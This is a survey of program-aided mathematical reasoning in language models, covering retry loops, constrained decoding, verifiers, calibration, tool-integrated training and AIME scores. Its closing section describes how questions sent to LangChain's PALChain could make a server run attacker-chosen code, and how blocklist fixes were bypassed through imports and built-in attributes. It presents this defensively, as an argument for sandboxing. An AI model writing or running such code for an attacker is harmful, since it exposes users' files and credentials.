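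Some of the generated programs show no working. One example from Al-Khalili and colleagues sets `x = 6`, adds a comment that 6 is the least common multiple of 3 and 2, and returns `x`. The interpreter ran the program, but the model had already found the answer. Al-Khalili and colleagues take such programs as a sign of memorization. But the model could equally have worked out such a small multiple as it wrote, and the code would look the same.

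To produce training data, Toshniwal and colleagues gave a model written solutions to translate into code, but many of the resulting programs just printed an answer copied from the solution. For a problem about four siblings, the program started with the children's ages instead of calculating them. Such programs were hard to filter out because the copying took so many forms, so the researchers replaced the intermediate results in the written solutions with letters so that the model could not copy them.

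A program can also reach the right answer by a method that makes no sense. One question gives the ratio of the areas of two squares as 25:36 and asks for the ratio of their perimeters, which is 5:6. The model made up a list of five possible answers and chose the one closest to 25/36, which happened to be 5/6. Toshniwal and colleagues found that such solutions were rare in their data.

Comments are an even less reliable record, since nothing checks them against the code. In its failed program about Seth and Brooke, ChatGPT correctly wrote in a comment that Seth is twice as old as Brooke, but the line beside it sets their age difference to 2 × 2.

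A correct program can also lead to a wrong answer when the model reads the output and writes the final answer itself, as in tool-integrated reasoning. In one of Toshniwal and colleagues' examples, a program correctly found that the 100th decimal digit of 13/90 is 4, and the model then answered 7. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls this failure "Tool Ignored" and uses a second model to look for it. It cannot happen in basic PAL, because the printed output is the answer.

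Skipped steps also allow arithmetic errors, because the interpreter prevents them only in calculations that the model writes as code. Al-Khalili and colleagues read 20 programs by Llama and StarCoder2 from the class that uses only basic operations. In eight of them, the model had calculated a step itself and written down a wrong number, which the interpreter then used in the rest of the calculation.

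A program is easier to check than a written solution because a reader can see which numbers it calculates and rerun it with different inputs, as Gao and colleagues did to build GSM-Hard. A program that only returns a fixed answer, such as 8, can't be checked this way.

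## Repairing programs and checking answers

If most wrong answers come from programs that run, getting more programs to run should help only a little. Researchers have tested this by sending error messages back to the model for another try, and by blocking invalid output while the model writes it. The gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 points, depending on why the output was unusable.

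### Retrying after an error message

In a retry loop, software runs the model's program and, if it fails, adds the error message to the prompt so the model can write a corrected version. When the bagel program uses the wrong name, Python reports the line number and the message `name 'bagel' is not defined`, which is usually enough for the model to fix the mistake. The loop ends when a program runs without an error or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

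A program based on a misreading of the problem, like the bagel program that prints 20, produces no such message, so the loop stops and accepts its answer. Step-by-step coding has the same weakness, as Kutakh's example about letters to pen pals showed.

A formalization error can trigger a retry if the program checks its own result. In Python, a line that starts with `assert` stops the program when a condition is false. ChatGPT's program for the ages of Seth and Brooke answered 14 instead of 16, and this line would have stopped it:

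```python
assert seth == 2 * brooke and (seth + 2) + (brooke + 2) == 28
```

But the model also writes the checks, usually from the same reading of the problem. If it misreads the price as $3 for all five bagels, it might check that Olivia has not spent more than she had, and the wrong answer of $20 would pass.

In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) tested a retry loop on competition problems. They prompt the model to write a complete SymPy program with checks. In the SymCode+ version, a program that raises an error or fails a check goes back to the model, up to a limit of two or three attempts. The table shows accuracy in percent and, for comparison, includes the best of three prompts for reasoning in words.

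| Model | Method | MATH (500 problems) | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | Words | 64.4 | 36.8 | 23.3 |
| | SymCode | 64.4 | 31.2 | 25.0 |
| | SymCode+ | 68.8 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | Words | 93.4 | 68.0 | 51.7 |
| | SymCode | 90.8 | 76.8 | 61.7 |
| | SymCode+ | 91.4 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | Words | 88.4 | 24.8 | 11.6 |
| | SymCode | 90.4 | 35.2 | 18.3 |
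| | SymCode+ | 93.2 | 38.4 | 21.6 |

Retries helped Llama 3.2 most, by 4.4 to 6.7 points, and GPT-5-nano by 0.6 to 3.3. Llama is the weakest of the three models at coding, and its first program failed on more than 28 percent of problems, so retries had more to repair. But the samples are small. On the 60 AIME problems, retries helped Llama solve four more and the other two models two more each. All the OlympiadBench scores are multiples of 0.8 percent, which suggests that they come from 125 problems rather than the 674 that Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues list.

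Even for Llama, most retries did not lead to a right answer. A retry starts only after a program has failed, so it hardly ever replaces a right answer, and the gain in accuracy is roughly the share of problems that retrying solved. If repaired programs had been right as often as programs that ran the first time, Llama could have made its gains by retrying 6 percent of the MATH problems, 15 percent of OlympiadBench and 21 percent of AIME, but it retried more than 28 percent. The problems where its first program failed were therefore harder than the others, or the code was not the only thing wrong.

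GPT-5-nano's remaining errors on AIME were mostly mistakes that a retry could not detect. In a manual review of SymCode's errors, 56.2 percent were misread problems and 31.3 percent were misused library functions. The rest were mainly endless loops and failed checks. These percentages are consistent with a total of 16 errors, but the model got 23 problems wrong without retries, so the review may have left some out.

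Some of the library errors are easy to repair. In one example, a program correctly found the two solutions (12, 18) and (18, 12), but crashed when it tried to add up the list of solutions to check that they came to 30. The error message points to the faulty line, and the math needs no change.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also removed parts of the method one after another. GPT-5-nano's accuracy on AIME fell from 65.0 to 61.7 percent without retries, to 58.5 percent when they also dropped the checks, and to 48.3 percent when they replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python. Exact algebra seems to have mattered more than either the retries or the checks.

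### Forcing the output to be valid

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and choosing one. In grammar-constrained generation, software sets the probability to zero for every token the grammar doesn't allow next. After `money_left = money_initial -`, for example, the model could write a name, a number or an opening bracket, but not a closing bracket. The result always parses if the model finishes it.

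A grammar prevents only some execution errors. Python's grammar accepts undefined names and functions with no `return` line, so the model could still write `bagel` without having defined it. Of the three most common failures that Długosz and colleagues found, a grammar can prevent syntax errors but not undefined names or functions that return nothing.

Forcing a model's output into a format can also make its answers worse. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a result from complexity theory. If the grammar allows only a short final answer, the model cannot write intermediate steps and has to find the answer in a fixed amount of computation, however long the problem is. The paper proves that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, a model with a fixed number of layers then cannot solve some problems that it could solve step by step, such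 as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The limitation disappears if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer.

Their method, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between double angle brackets, where the model writes its formulas. They tested it on a version of GSM-Symbolic with letters in place of numbers, so each answer is a formula, and used a solver to check whether it was equivalent to the reference. The table averages their results for nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A formula counts as valid if it parses. The last column is calculated from the other two.

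| Method | Accuracy (%) | Valid formulas (%) | Accuracy on valid formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only, no grammar | 27.0 | 86.0 | 31.4 |
| Formula only, with grammar | 28.3 | 96.2 | 29.4 |
| Reasoning, no grammar | 31.6 | 88.9 | 35.5 |
| CRANE | 36.7 | 93.7 | 39.1 |

When the models wrote only a formula, the grammar raised the share of valid answers by 10 percentage points but the share of correct answers by only 1.3 points. About one in eight of the extra valid formulas was correct, compared with almost one in three of those that were valid without the grammar.

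CRANE beat free reasoning with all nine models, and its accuracy rose by as much as its share of valid formulas did. Since many valid formulas are wrong, better syntax alone would have added less. CRANE also limits formulas to variables that appear in the question, which may have prevented some errors other than syntax errors. The results of Banerjee and colleagues show syntax errors with every model except the smallest, although they write that CRANE produced none. With those eight models, between 5 and 12 percent of the formulas did not parse.

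In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply the constraint even later. The model writes its whole solution freely, and when it would otherwise stop, the software makes it add the final answer in a fixed format. This method averaged 53.9 percent on the formula test with eight of the same models, compared with 35.5 percent for CRANE. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because Nguyen and colleagues marked the formulas by hand and accepted different ways of dividing and rounding.

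They did so because some reference answers are faulty. One question asks how long a fog bank takes to cover a city y miles wide if it covers d miles every t minutes. The reference, `y//d*t`, uses whole-number division, so for a city 43 miles wide and fog that covers 3 miles every 10 minutes, it gives 140 minutes instead of a little over 143. A solver that compares formulas with this reference would probably reject the correct formula.

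CRANE's grammar also leaves out `round()`, which some questions need. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in other code generation tasks. With a complete grammar, constrained generation significantly improved two of three models and made no difference to the third, which was the best at coding. When the grammar lacked features of the language, the share of correct programs fell by up to 97 percent.

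Fixing the format of answers can raise accuracy a lot when the format is the only thing wrong. On GSM8K without examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.8 percent when it reasoned freely, but only 47 percent of its answers were in the form that the scoring software looked for. When Nguyen and colleagues forced the format of only the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged, every answer was usable and accuracy rose to 76.2 percent. About 78 percent of the previously unusable answers were right, compared with 74 percent of those that were already usable. Qwen3-8B already put every answer in the right form, and its score rose only from 91.7 to 91.8 percent.

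The timing of the constraint matters too. Qwen3-1.7B scored 66.9 percent when it had to write both its reasoning and its answer in the fixed format, although 98 percent of those answers were usable. Forcing the final answer can also introduce an error. In one case the model wrongly concluded that a pension was $52,500, and its forced answer was 52.

Very small models may lose more than they gain from a strict format. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple puzzles, including arithmetic about balls in a box. When the prompt merely asked for a structured answer, 61.5 percent of the outputs were valid and 19.7 percent contained the right answer. When the software forced a format with room only for the answer, all the outputs were valid but only 11.0 percent were right. The share that were both valid and right, which is what a program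 that needs valid input could use, fell from 12.0 to 11.0 percent. One of the three models did improve, because it had followed the format so badly when it was only asked to.

Ray also had a model fill in calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether or not the software enforced the format, but enforcing it lowered accuracy from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. The model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, for example. No error message would have prompted a retry, since a calendar would accept a three-hour meeting.

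### Judging finished programs

Another approach is to have the model write many programs and train a second model, called a verifier, to pick the right one. Cobbe and colleagues had used verifiers for written solutions. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023) did the same for programs in *LEVER*, and also gave the verifier the result each program returned. For GSM8K, they sampled programs for about 6,000 training problems, marked each program as right or wrong by its answer, and trained a small language model to tell the right programs from the wrong ones.

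The verifier estimates the probability that a program is correct. The software multiplies this by the probability the first model assigned to the program, then adds up the products for all programs with the same answer. Suppose the programs for the bagel problem have the probabilities from an example in the paper. The model's most likely program, with probability 0.35, misreads the price and returns 20. The verifier gives it a 0.15 chance of being correct, so the score for 20 is 0.35 × 0.15, or about 0.05. Two less likely programs return 8, and their combined score is 0.27 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.95, or about 0.35. The software therefore answers 8.

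With Codex, the most likely program solved 67.2 percent of GSM8K. Sampling 100 programs, discarding those that failed to run and taking the most probable of the rest raised this to 72.6 percent. Using the verifier to pick out the correct programs among those that ran raised it to 84.5 percent, and this last step accounted for more than two thirds of the total gain. In earlier papers, a plain vote on many Codex programs had reached about 80 percent, so the verifier improved on voting by four or five points.

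Ni and colleagues also tried using the code model itself as the verifier, with a few examples in the prompt. This worked less well than discarding failed programs, which is consistent with ChatGPT's weak judgment when choosing between its own written answer and its own program. A trained verifier can learn typical signs of error, such as a fraction where the answer should be a whole number. However, its training programs are labeled only by whether their answers are correct, so some of those labeled correct were right by luck.

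Later work has trained verifiers with reinforcement learning. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) contrasts its method, RewardRanker, with LEVER, which leaves the model that writes the programs unchanged. RewardRanker trains in repeated rounds on both correct and incorrect solutions to improve the generated code as well.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

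Agreement among programs can also help users decide which answers to doubt. If a model writes ten programs for a problem and nine give the same answer, the software can assign that answer 90 percent confidence. A model is well calibrated if answers with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of problems at each confidence level, and zero is best. Suppose a model answers 100 problems. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and it gets 48 right, or 80 percent. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.5, and it gets 12 right, or 30 percent. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

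*Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) compared PAL and chain of thought in this way, with ten samples per problem. The study used two LLaMA models and two OpenAI models on five sets of problems, including GSM8K and GSM-Hard. The table shows the calibration error on those two sets.

| Model | GSM8K, words | GSM8K, PAL | GSM-Hard, words | GSM-Hard, PAL |
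|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Across all five datasets, PAL was better calibrated in all ten comparisons using OpenAI models and in five of the ten using LLaMA models. PAL was also usually more accurate, which could explain the better calibration, so Kabra and colleagues fitted a statistical model that controls for accuracy. PAL still lowered calibration error by about 0.10 for the OpenAI models, but its effect for the LLaMA models was close to zero and not significant. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten comparisons in each family. On GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo's programs were better calibrated than its written answers despite being slightly less accurate, at 82.4 against 84.0 percent.

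A model can have a low calibration error without being able to identify its own mistakes. LLaMA2-70B had an error of only 0.07 on GSM-Hard when it reasoned in words, and it solved 21 percent of the problems. It could get an error that low by giving low confidence to nearly every answer.

Kabra and colleagues link good calibration to samples that resemble one another. Nearly all PAL programs store the numbers, calculate and return the result, so they vary mainly in the calculation. When the researchers made LLaMA2-70B's samples more alike by reducing the randomness of its sampling, PAL's calibration error on GSM8K fell to 0.036 but rose to 0.257 at the lowest setting. At that setting the model wrote almost the same program ten times, so its confidence seemed high whether or not the program was right.

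### Comparing a written answer with a program

Ten copies of one program provide little more evidence than a single copy. Agreement between a written answer and a program is more informative, because the two methods tend to fail in different ways. Suppose a model working in words always solves the same 80 of 100 problems. On ten others it makes slips that give a different wrong number each time, and on the last ten it makes misreadings that always give the same wrong number. If it answers every problem twice in words, the two answers agree on 90 problems, and 80 of those (89 percent) are right.

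Now suppose the second answer comes from a program. Programs also solve 80 problems, 70 of them the same ones, and they share only three of the misreadings. The two answers agree on 73 problems, and 70 of those are right, or 96 percent. The answers agree less often than before, but a higher share of the agreed answers are right.

Saparkhan and colleagues used this idea to reduce the computation needed for voting. Their software first generates one written answer and one program, and stops if the results match. Otherwise it keeps alternating between the two until any written answer matches any program's result, one answer has a clear lead, or it reaches 40 answers. The table shows averages over five models and five problem sets. In the stricter version, only a match between the first written answer and the first program's result counts as agreement.

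| Method | Answers per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One written answer | 1 | 81.4 |
| 40 written answers, vote | 40 | 84.6 |
| Written answers until one has a clear lead | 7.2 | 84.6 |
| Any written answer matches any program | 4.3 | 85.4 |
| First written answer matches first program | 6.3 | 85.6 |
| 20 written answers and 20 programs, best vote | 40 | 85.7 |

The fourth method used 9.3 times fewer answers than a 40-answer vote and was slightly more accurate than a vote on written answers alone. Two answers were enough for 78.6 percent of the problems. GSM8K needed 2.6 answers per problem on average and MATH needed 8.1. Running a program took less than half a second, which is little compared with the time saved. Compared with taking a single written answer, though, the method needs about four times as many answers to gain four points of accuracy.

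Saparkhan and colleagues also tested stopping when the first two written answers matched, or when the first two programs gave the same answer. Both versions were less accurate than stopping when a written answer matched a program's answer, and both used more answers.

They also estimated that an agreed answer is "safe" between 99.1 and 99.9 percent of the time, where safe means that the answer is right or that the full vote would also have been wrong. By these estimates, stopping early almost never loses a right answer that the full vote would have found. The figures don't measure how often agreed answers are right.

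Agreement between answers is a weaker signal of correctness in a small model. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 used separate adapters for reasoning in words and writing programs, stopping as soon as two answers matched gave 49.8 percent accuracy on MATH, while voting on 40 answers reasoned in words gave 51.4 percent. A more cautious stopping rule, with thresholds estimated from training problems, reached 51.6 percent but needed 11.8 answers per problem, compared with 8.4 for stopping at the first match.

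When a written answer and a program agree on a wrong result, both usually come from the same misreading of the problem. In one example from Saparkhan and colleagues, both treated the year an investment breaks even as the first year of profit. The lemon tree program in the Program of Thoughts prompt contains the same mistake, and a written solution with that misreading would lead to the same answer.

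## Program-aided reasoning in current models and products

Saparkhan and colleagues' software compares a written answer with a program, but the model produces the two separately. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model combines words and code in a single attempt and reads each program's output before it goes on. If q is the question, t text, c code, o the interpreter's output and a the answer, an attempt has this form:

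q, t₁, c₁, o₁, t₂, c₂, o₂, …, tₙ, cₙ, oₙ, a

A PAL attempt is just q, c, o.

Invalid code does less harm in the longer form, because the model can read an error message and correct the program, as in a retry loop. The share of failed programs is therefore no longer a measure of how many problems failed.

PAL and Program of Thoughts relied on prompts alone. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* describes two later stages. From about 2023, researchers fine-tuned models on examples of tool use, because repeated prompting was slow and long exchanges between model and tool often broke down. From 2024, they added reinforcement learning, because fixed examples gave models little practice in recovering from errors. Commercial developers also adopted reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2025) used it to teach its o3 and o4-mini models when to use a tool as well as how.

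### How models misuse the interpreter

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) argue that models which alternate between words and code waste much of what an interpreter offers. The bagel problem can illustrate three habits they describe. A model may work out in words that Olivia has $8 left, then run `print(23 - 5 * 3)` only to confirm it. It may explain every step in words, then write a program that repeats the explanation. Or it may multiply 5 by 3 in words, wrongly get 18, and write `print(23 - 18)`. Al-Khalili and colleagues also found errors of this kind.

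Only the error with 18 leads directly to a wrong answer. Repeating the work in code mostly adds time, and a check can catch a mistake.

Their method, THINC (short for "thinking in code"), removes the text between programs. The model writes one short plan in words and then only code, with any further notes as comments:

q, t₁, c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂, …, cₙ, oₙ, a

One problem from the 2026 AIME competition asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab, where a and b are different positive integers. In its plan, the larger THINC model rewrote a + b + ab as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, but it used a search anyway. Its first program tried the possible pairs and printed 70, the right answer. Four more programs reran the search with a different loop, counted odd and even values, recounted using the product formula, and listed the 30 numbers that do not work. The model still used most of its programs to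 confirm an answer it already had, although it now did so in code.

The formula also allows a short solution by hand. A number from 1 to 100 works if adding 1 to it gives a product of two different factors greater than 1. The sums run from 2 to 101, and removing the 26 primes and the squares 4, 9, 25 and 49 leaves 70.

THINC seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that writing a full solution in words before the program reduces code translation errors, but Li and colleagues worked mostly with weaker models and easier problems, where misreading the question was a large part of the difficulty. THINC also keeps the opening plan, in which a model can still restate the question.

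### Training with an interpreter

To get examples of this style, Hwang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-27B three worked solutions and had it solve problems from two existing collections. One of these, OpenMathReasoning, comes from the winning entry in the second AI Mathematical Olympiad prize competition. The researchers kept a solution only if the answer was right, every program ran, there were at least three programs, and the plan took up less than half the text. They then fine-tuned two smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the remaining 12,200 solutions.

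In the reinforcement learning that followed, each model made eight attempts at a problem and ran code as it went. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if not. The training signal compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hwang and colleagues therefore dropped problems the model always solved. They also doubled the limit on programs per attempt from 20 to 40 in the last stage.

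This reward does not depend directly on whether the programs run. A crash lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong final answer, and a faulty program that prints the right number by luck gets full credit.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of competition problems: the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), and BeyondAIME, a harder set.

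| Version | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, in words | 32.2 | 65.0 |
| Original model, prompted to use Python | 29.8 | 62.6 |
| After fine-tuning on the examples | 18.1 | 48.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.8 | 78.1 |

Giving the original models an interpreter did not help them, and fine-tuning on examples of the new style made both much worse. All of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which added about 25 points to the smaller model and 30 to the larger one. The original models are therefore a poor baseline for judging the style itself, since they did not get the same additional reinforcement learning.

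ASTER-4B is a better comparison because it started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and went through similar reinforcement learning, but it alternates between words and code. It averaged 73.8 percent, about four points less than THINC. Most of this gap comes from AIME 2024, where THINC led by 9.5 points, and AIME 2026, where it led by 7.2. On the other three sets, the lead was about two points or less. Hwang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to track THINC's progress during training, so its lead there could be slightly inflated if they chose any settings by that score. THINC used less computation, averaging 6.1 programs per problem to ASTER's 11.1.

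THINC-4B also beat Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model that reasons in words and averaged 75.2 percent. The test limited every answer to about 32,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of the larger model's longer solutions.

### Where THINC's answers come from

The final answer appeared in the output of at least one program in 99.2 percent of attempts by THINC-4B, compared with 88.4 percent for ReTool (32 billion parameters) and 74.3 percent for rStar2-Agent (14 billion).

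However, this test is easy to pass. A program that prints a number the model worked out in its plan would pass, and so would an answer that happens to match an unrelated part of the output. The second program in the AIME example printed all 70 values, which cover about three quarters of the numbers from 5 to 99.

The figure is also a poor guide to accuracy. THINC-4B got about 22 percent of its answers wrong, and fewer than 1 percent of its answers were missing from the interpreter's output. So in at least a fifth of its attempts, it gave a wrong answer that a program had printed. Most of these mistakes probably came from formalization errors or faulty methods, since the calculations ran.

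Hwang and colleagues also found that when an attempt began with one, two or three crashes in a row, THINC-4B still reached the right answer 64 to 69 percent of the time. ASTER did so 52.1 percent of the time after one crash. After five crashes, THINC recovered in 33.3 percent of cases, ASTER in 18.5 percent and rStar2-Agent in none. Attempts rarely begin with five crashes, so these last figures are probably based on few attempts. The models also crashed on different problems, and some may have had easier ones than others.

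After fine-tuning alone, the larger model recovered from a first crash 42.9 percent of the time, even though the fine-tuning examples contained no crashes. Reinforcement learning raised this rate by more than 20 percentage points, presumably because the model's own code crashed during training and the model was rewarded for recovering.

### Scores with and without Python

Developers often publish AIME scores both with and without code. The 2025 exams contain 30 problems. A Google DeepMind comparison gives both scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other two rows combine figures from different sources. o3's lower score comes from Google DeepMind's comparison for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro and is presumably a score without tools. OpenAI tested its downloadable model gpt-oss-20b with tools, and Hwang and colleagues tested it without them.

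| Model | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| o3 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8 | 98.7 | 28.9 |

The gap for gpt-oss-20b is the largest and the least informative. Hwang and colleagues set the model to medium reasoning effort and limited the length of its answers, so the 28.9 points combine the effects of Python and of less reasoning. The o3 figures come from two companies, whose prompts and number of attempts may differ. Only the first two rows come close to testing the same model with and without the tool, and even there the gap does not show whether Python prevented arithmetic slips, checked answers, or replaced the intended solution with a search.

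AIME problems are particularly open to search because their authors meant them for pencil and paper. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* recommends disregarding AIME scores with Python for this reason. It gives the example of Problem 15 from 2025, which no model had solved in the independent tests it consulted. The problem asks for the number of ordered triples (a, b, c) of positive integers up to 3⁶, or 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. By hand this takes some number theory. In Python, a few lines are enough:

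```python
from collections import Counter

m = 3**7
cubes = Counter(a**3 % m for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1))
total = 0
for x in cubes:
    for y in cubes:
        total += cubes[x] * cubes[y] * cubes[(-x - y) % m]
print(total)
```

The program counts how often each remainder occurs among the cubes, then finds the third remainder that completes each pair. This takes at most about 530,000 steps. A simpler program that tried every triple would take 387 million and could well run out of time. Writing the program therefore still takes some skill, though not the skill the exam is meant to test.

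OpenAI reported 99.5 percent for o4-mini with Python but gave a similar warning that such scores should not be compared with those of models without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the warning and reports 94.6 percent for GPT-5 without tools.

Python also hides differences between models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87 percent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 95 percent, but both scored 100 with it. For the small Qwen3 models, Python alone lowered the average by 2.4 points. A large gain therefore seems to require a model that has already learned to use the tool, and developers usually teach this together with better reasoning. Because Gemini 3 Pro and the 2022 Codex model also differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning, prompts and number of programs per problem, comparing their scores cannot show how much of the progress came from the interpreter.

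### Tests that have become too easy

Even without the gap, AIME is no longer very informative about the best models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated, according to its *AIME* page. In April 2026, the top model on that page, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a score of 98.13 percent, and two others had 96.88 percent.

GSM8K reached this point earlier, as the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. A model that scores 98 percent on the full test set misses about 26 of the 1,319 questions. Chance alone can move such a score by about 0.8 points in either direction, and some of the remaining errors come from doubtful reference answers. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3 Pro omits GSM8K and lists AIME and the harder MathArena Apex as its math tests.

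GSM8K is still useful for comparing methods on small models, because their scores are low enough for differences to show. It also suits studies of invalid code, since small models produce more of it.

Some of the strongest results on the hardest problems came without an interpreter. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as reporting that an experimental model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems under the same rules as human contestants, with no tools. These problems require written proofs, so there is no single number for a program to print. Models have also become much better at long calculations in words. Epoch AI reports that xAI's Grok 4 solved a probability problem about a hexagon by setting up a fourfold integral, whereas the official solution uses a short geometric argument.

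### Why generated programs need isolation

Outside research, a company's server may run a program written to answer a stranger's question. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes PALChain, which implements Gao and colleagues' method. PALChain sends a question to a model, adds `print(solution())` to the program the model returns, and runs it.

Whoever types the question can therefore influence what the server runs. Someone could ask for a program that copies private files, and the model might write it. If the program runs with the application's permissions, it can access whatever the application can, including passwords and customer data.

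NIST's *CVE-2023-38896 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that a remote attacker could run any code through the two PALChain functions that load ready-made prompts, one of them for math problems. It rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 (critical), partly because an attack needs no account and no action by anyone else. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) and *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) cover related flaws.

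| Published | Entry | What let harmful code run | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CVE-2023-36258 | Python functions that run commands or other code | LangChain before 0.0.236 |
| August 2023 | CVE-2023-38896 | The functions that load the ready-made prompts | LangChain 0.0.194 and earlier |
| October 2023 | CVE-2023-44467 | Imports, which got around the fix for CVE-2023-36258 | LangChain before 0.0.306 |
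| February 2024 | CVE-2024-27444 | Built-in attributes, which got around the October fix | langchain_experimental before 0.0.52 |

LangChain's fixes checked each program before running it and rejected any that contained forbidden names. But Python code can reach the same function in many ways, and the list has to cover all of them. In August 2023, between the first fix and its bypass, Gruevski warned in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* (2023) that these measures could not replace isolation. Isolation has to be outside the Python process that runs the package, because a program inside that process shares the application's memory and permissions. In a separate container with no network connection, no passwords and limits on time and memory, a harmful program can damage little besides the container.

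Researchers also need isolation, because they run too much code to read first. THINC's training used eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or about 410,000 attempts in the first 400 steps, and each attempt could include up to 20 programs.

A later version of PALChain bans six function names, nine attributes and, by default, all imports. It stops programs after 10 seconds, and it will not start unless the developer sets the `allow_dangerous_code` option. According to its documentation, these checks are "not a replacement for a proper sandbox".

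The checks also make some working programs invalid. For example, PALChain's default settings reject a program that begins with `import math` to call `math.lcm(4, 6)`, even though it is harmless and gives the right answer. A developer who runs the code in a sandbox could allow the import.
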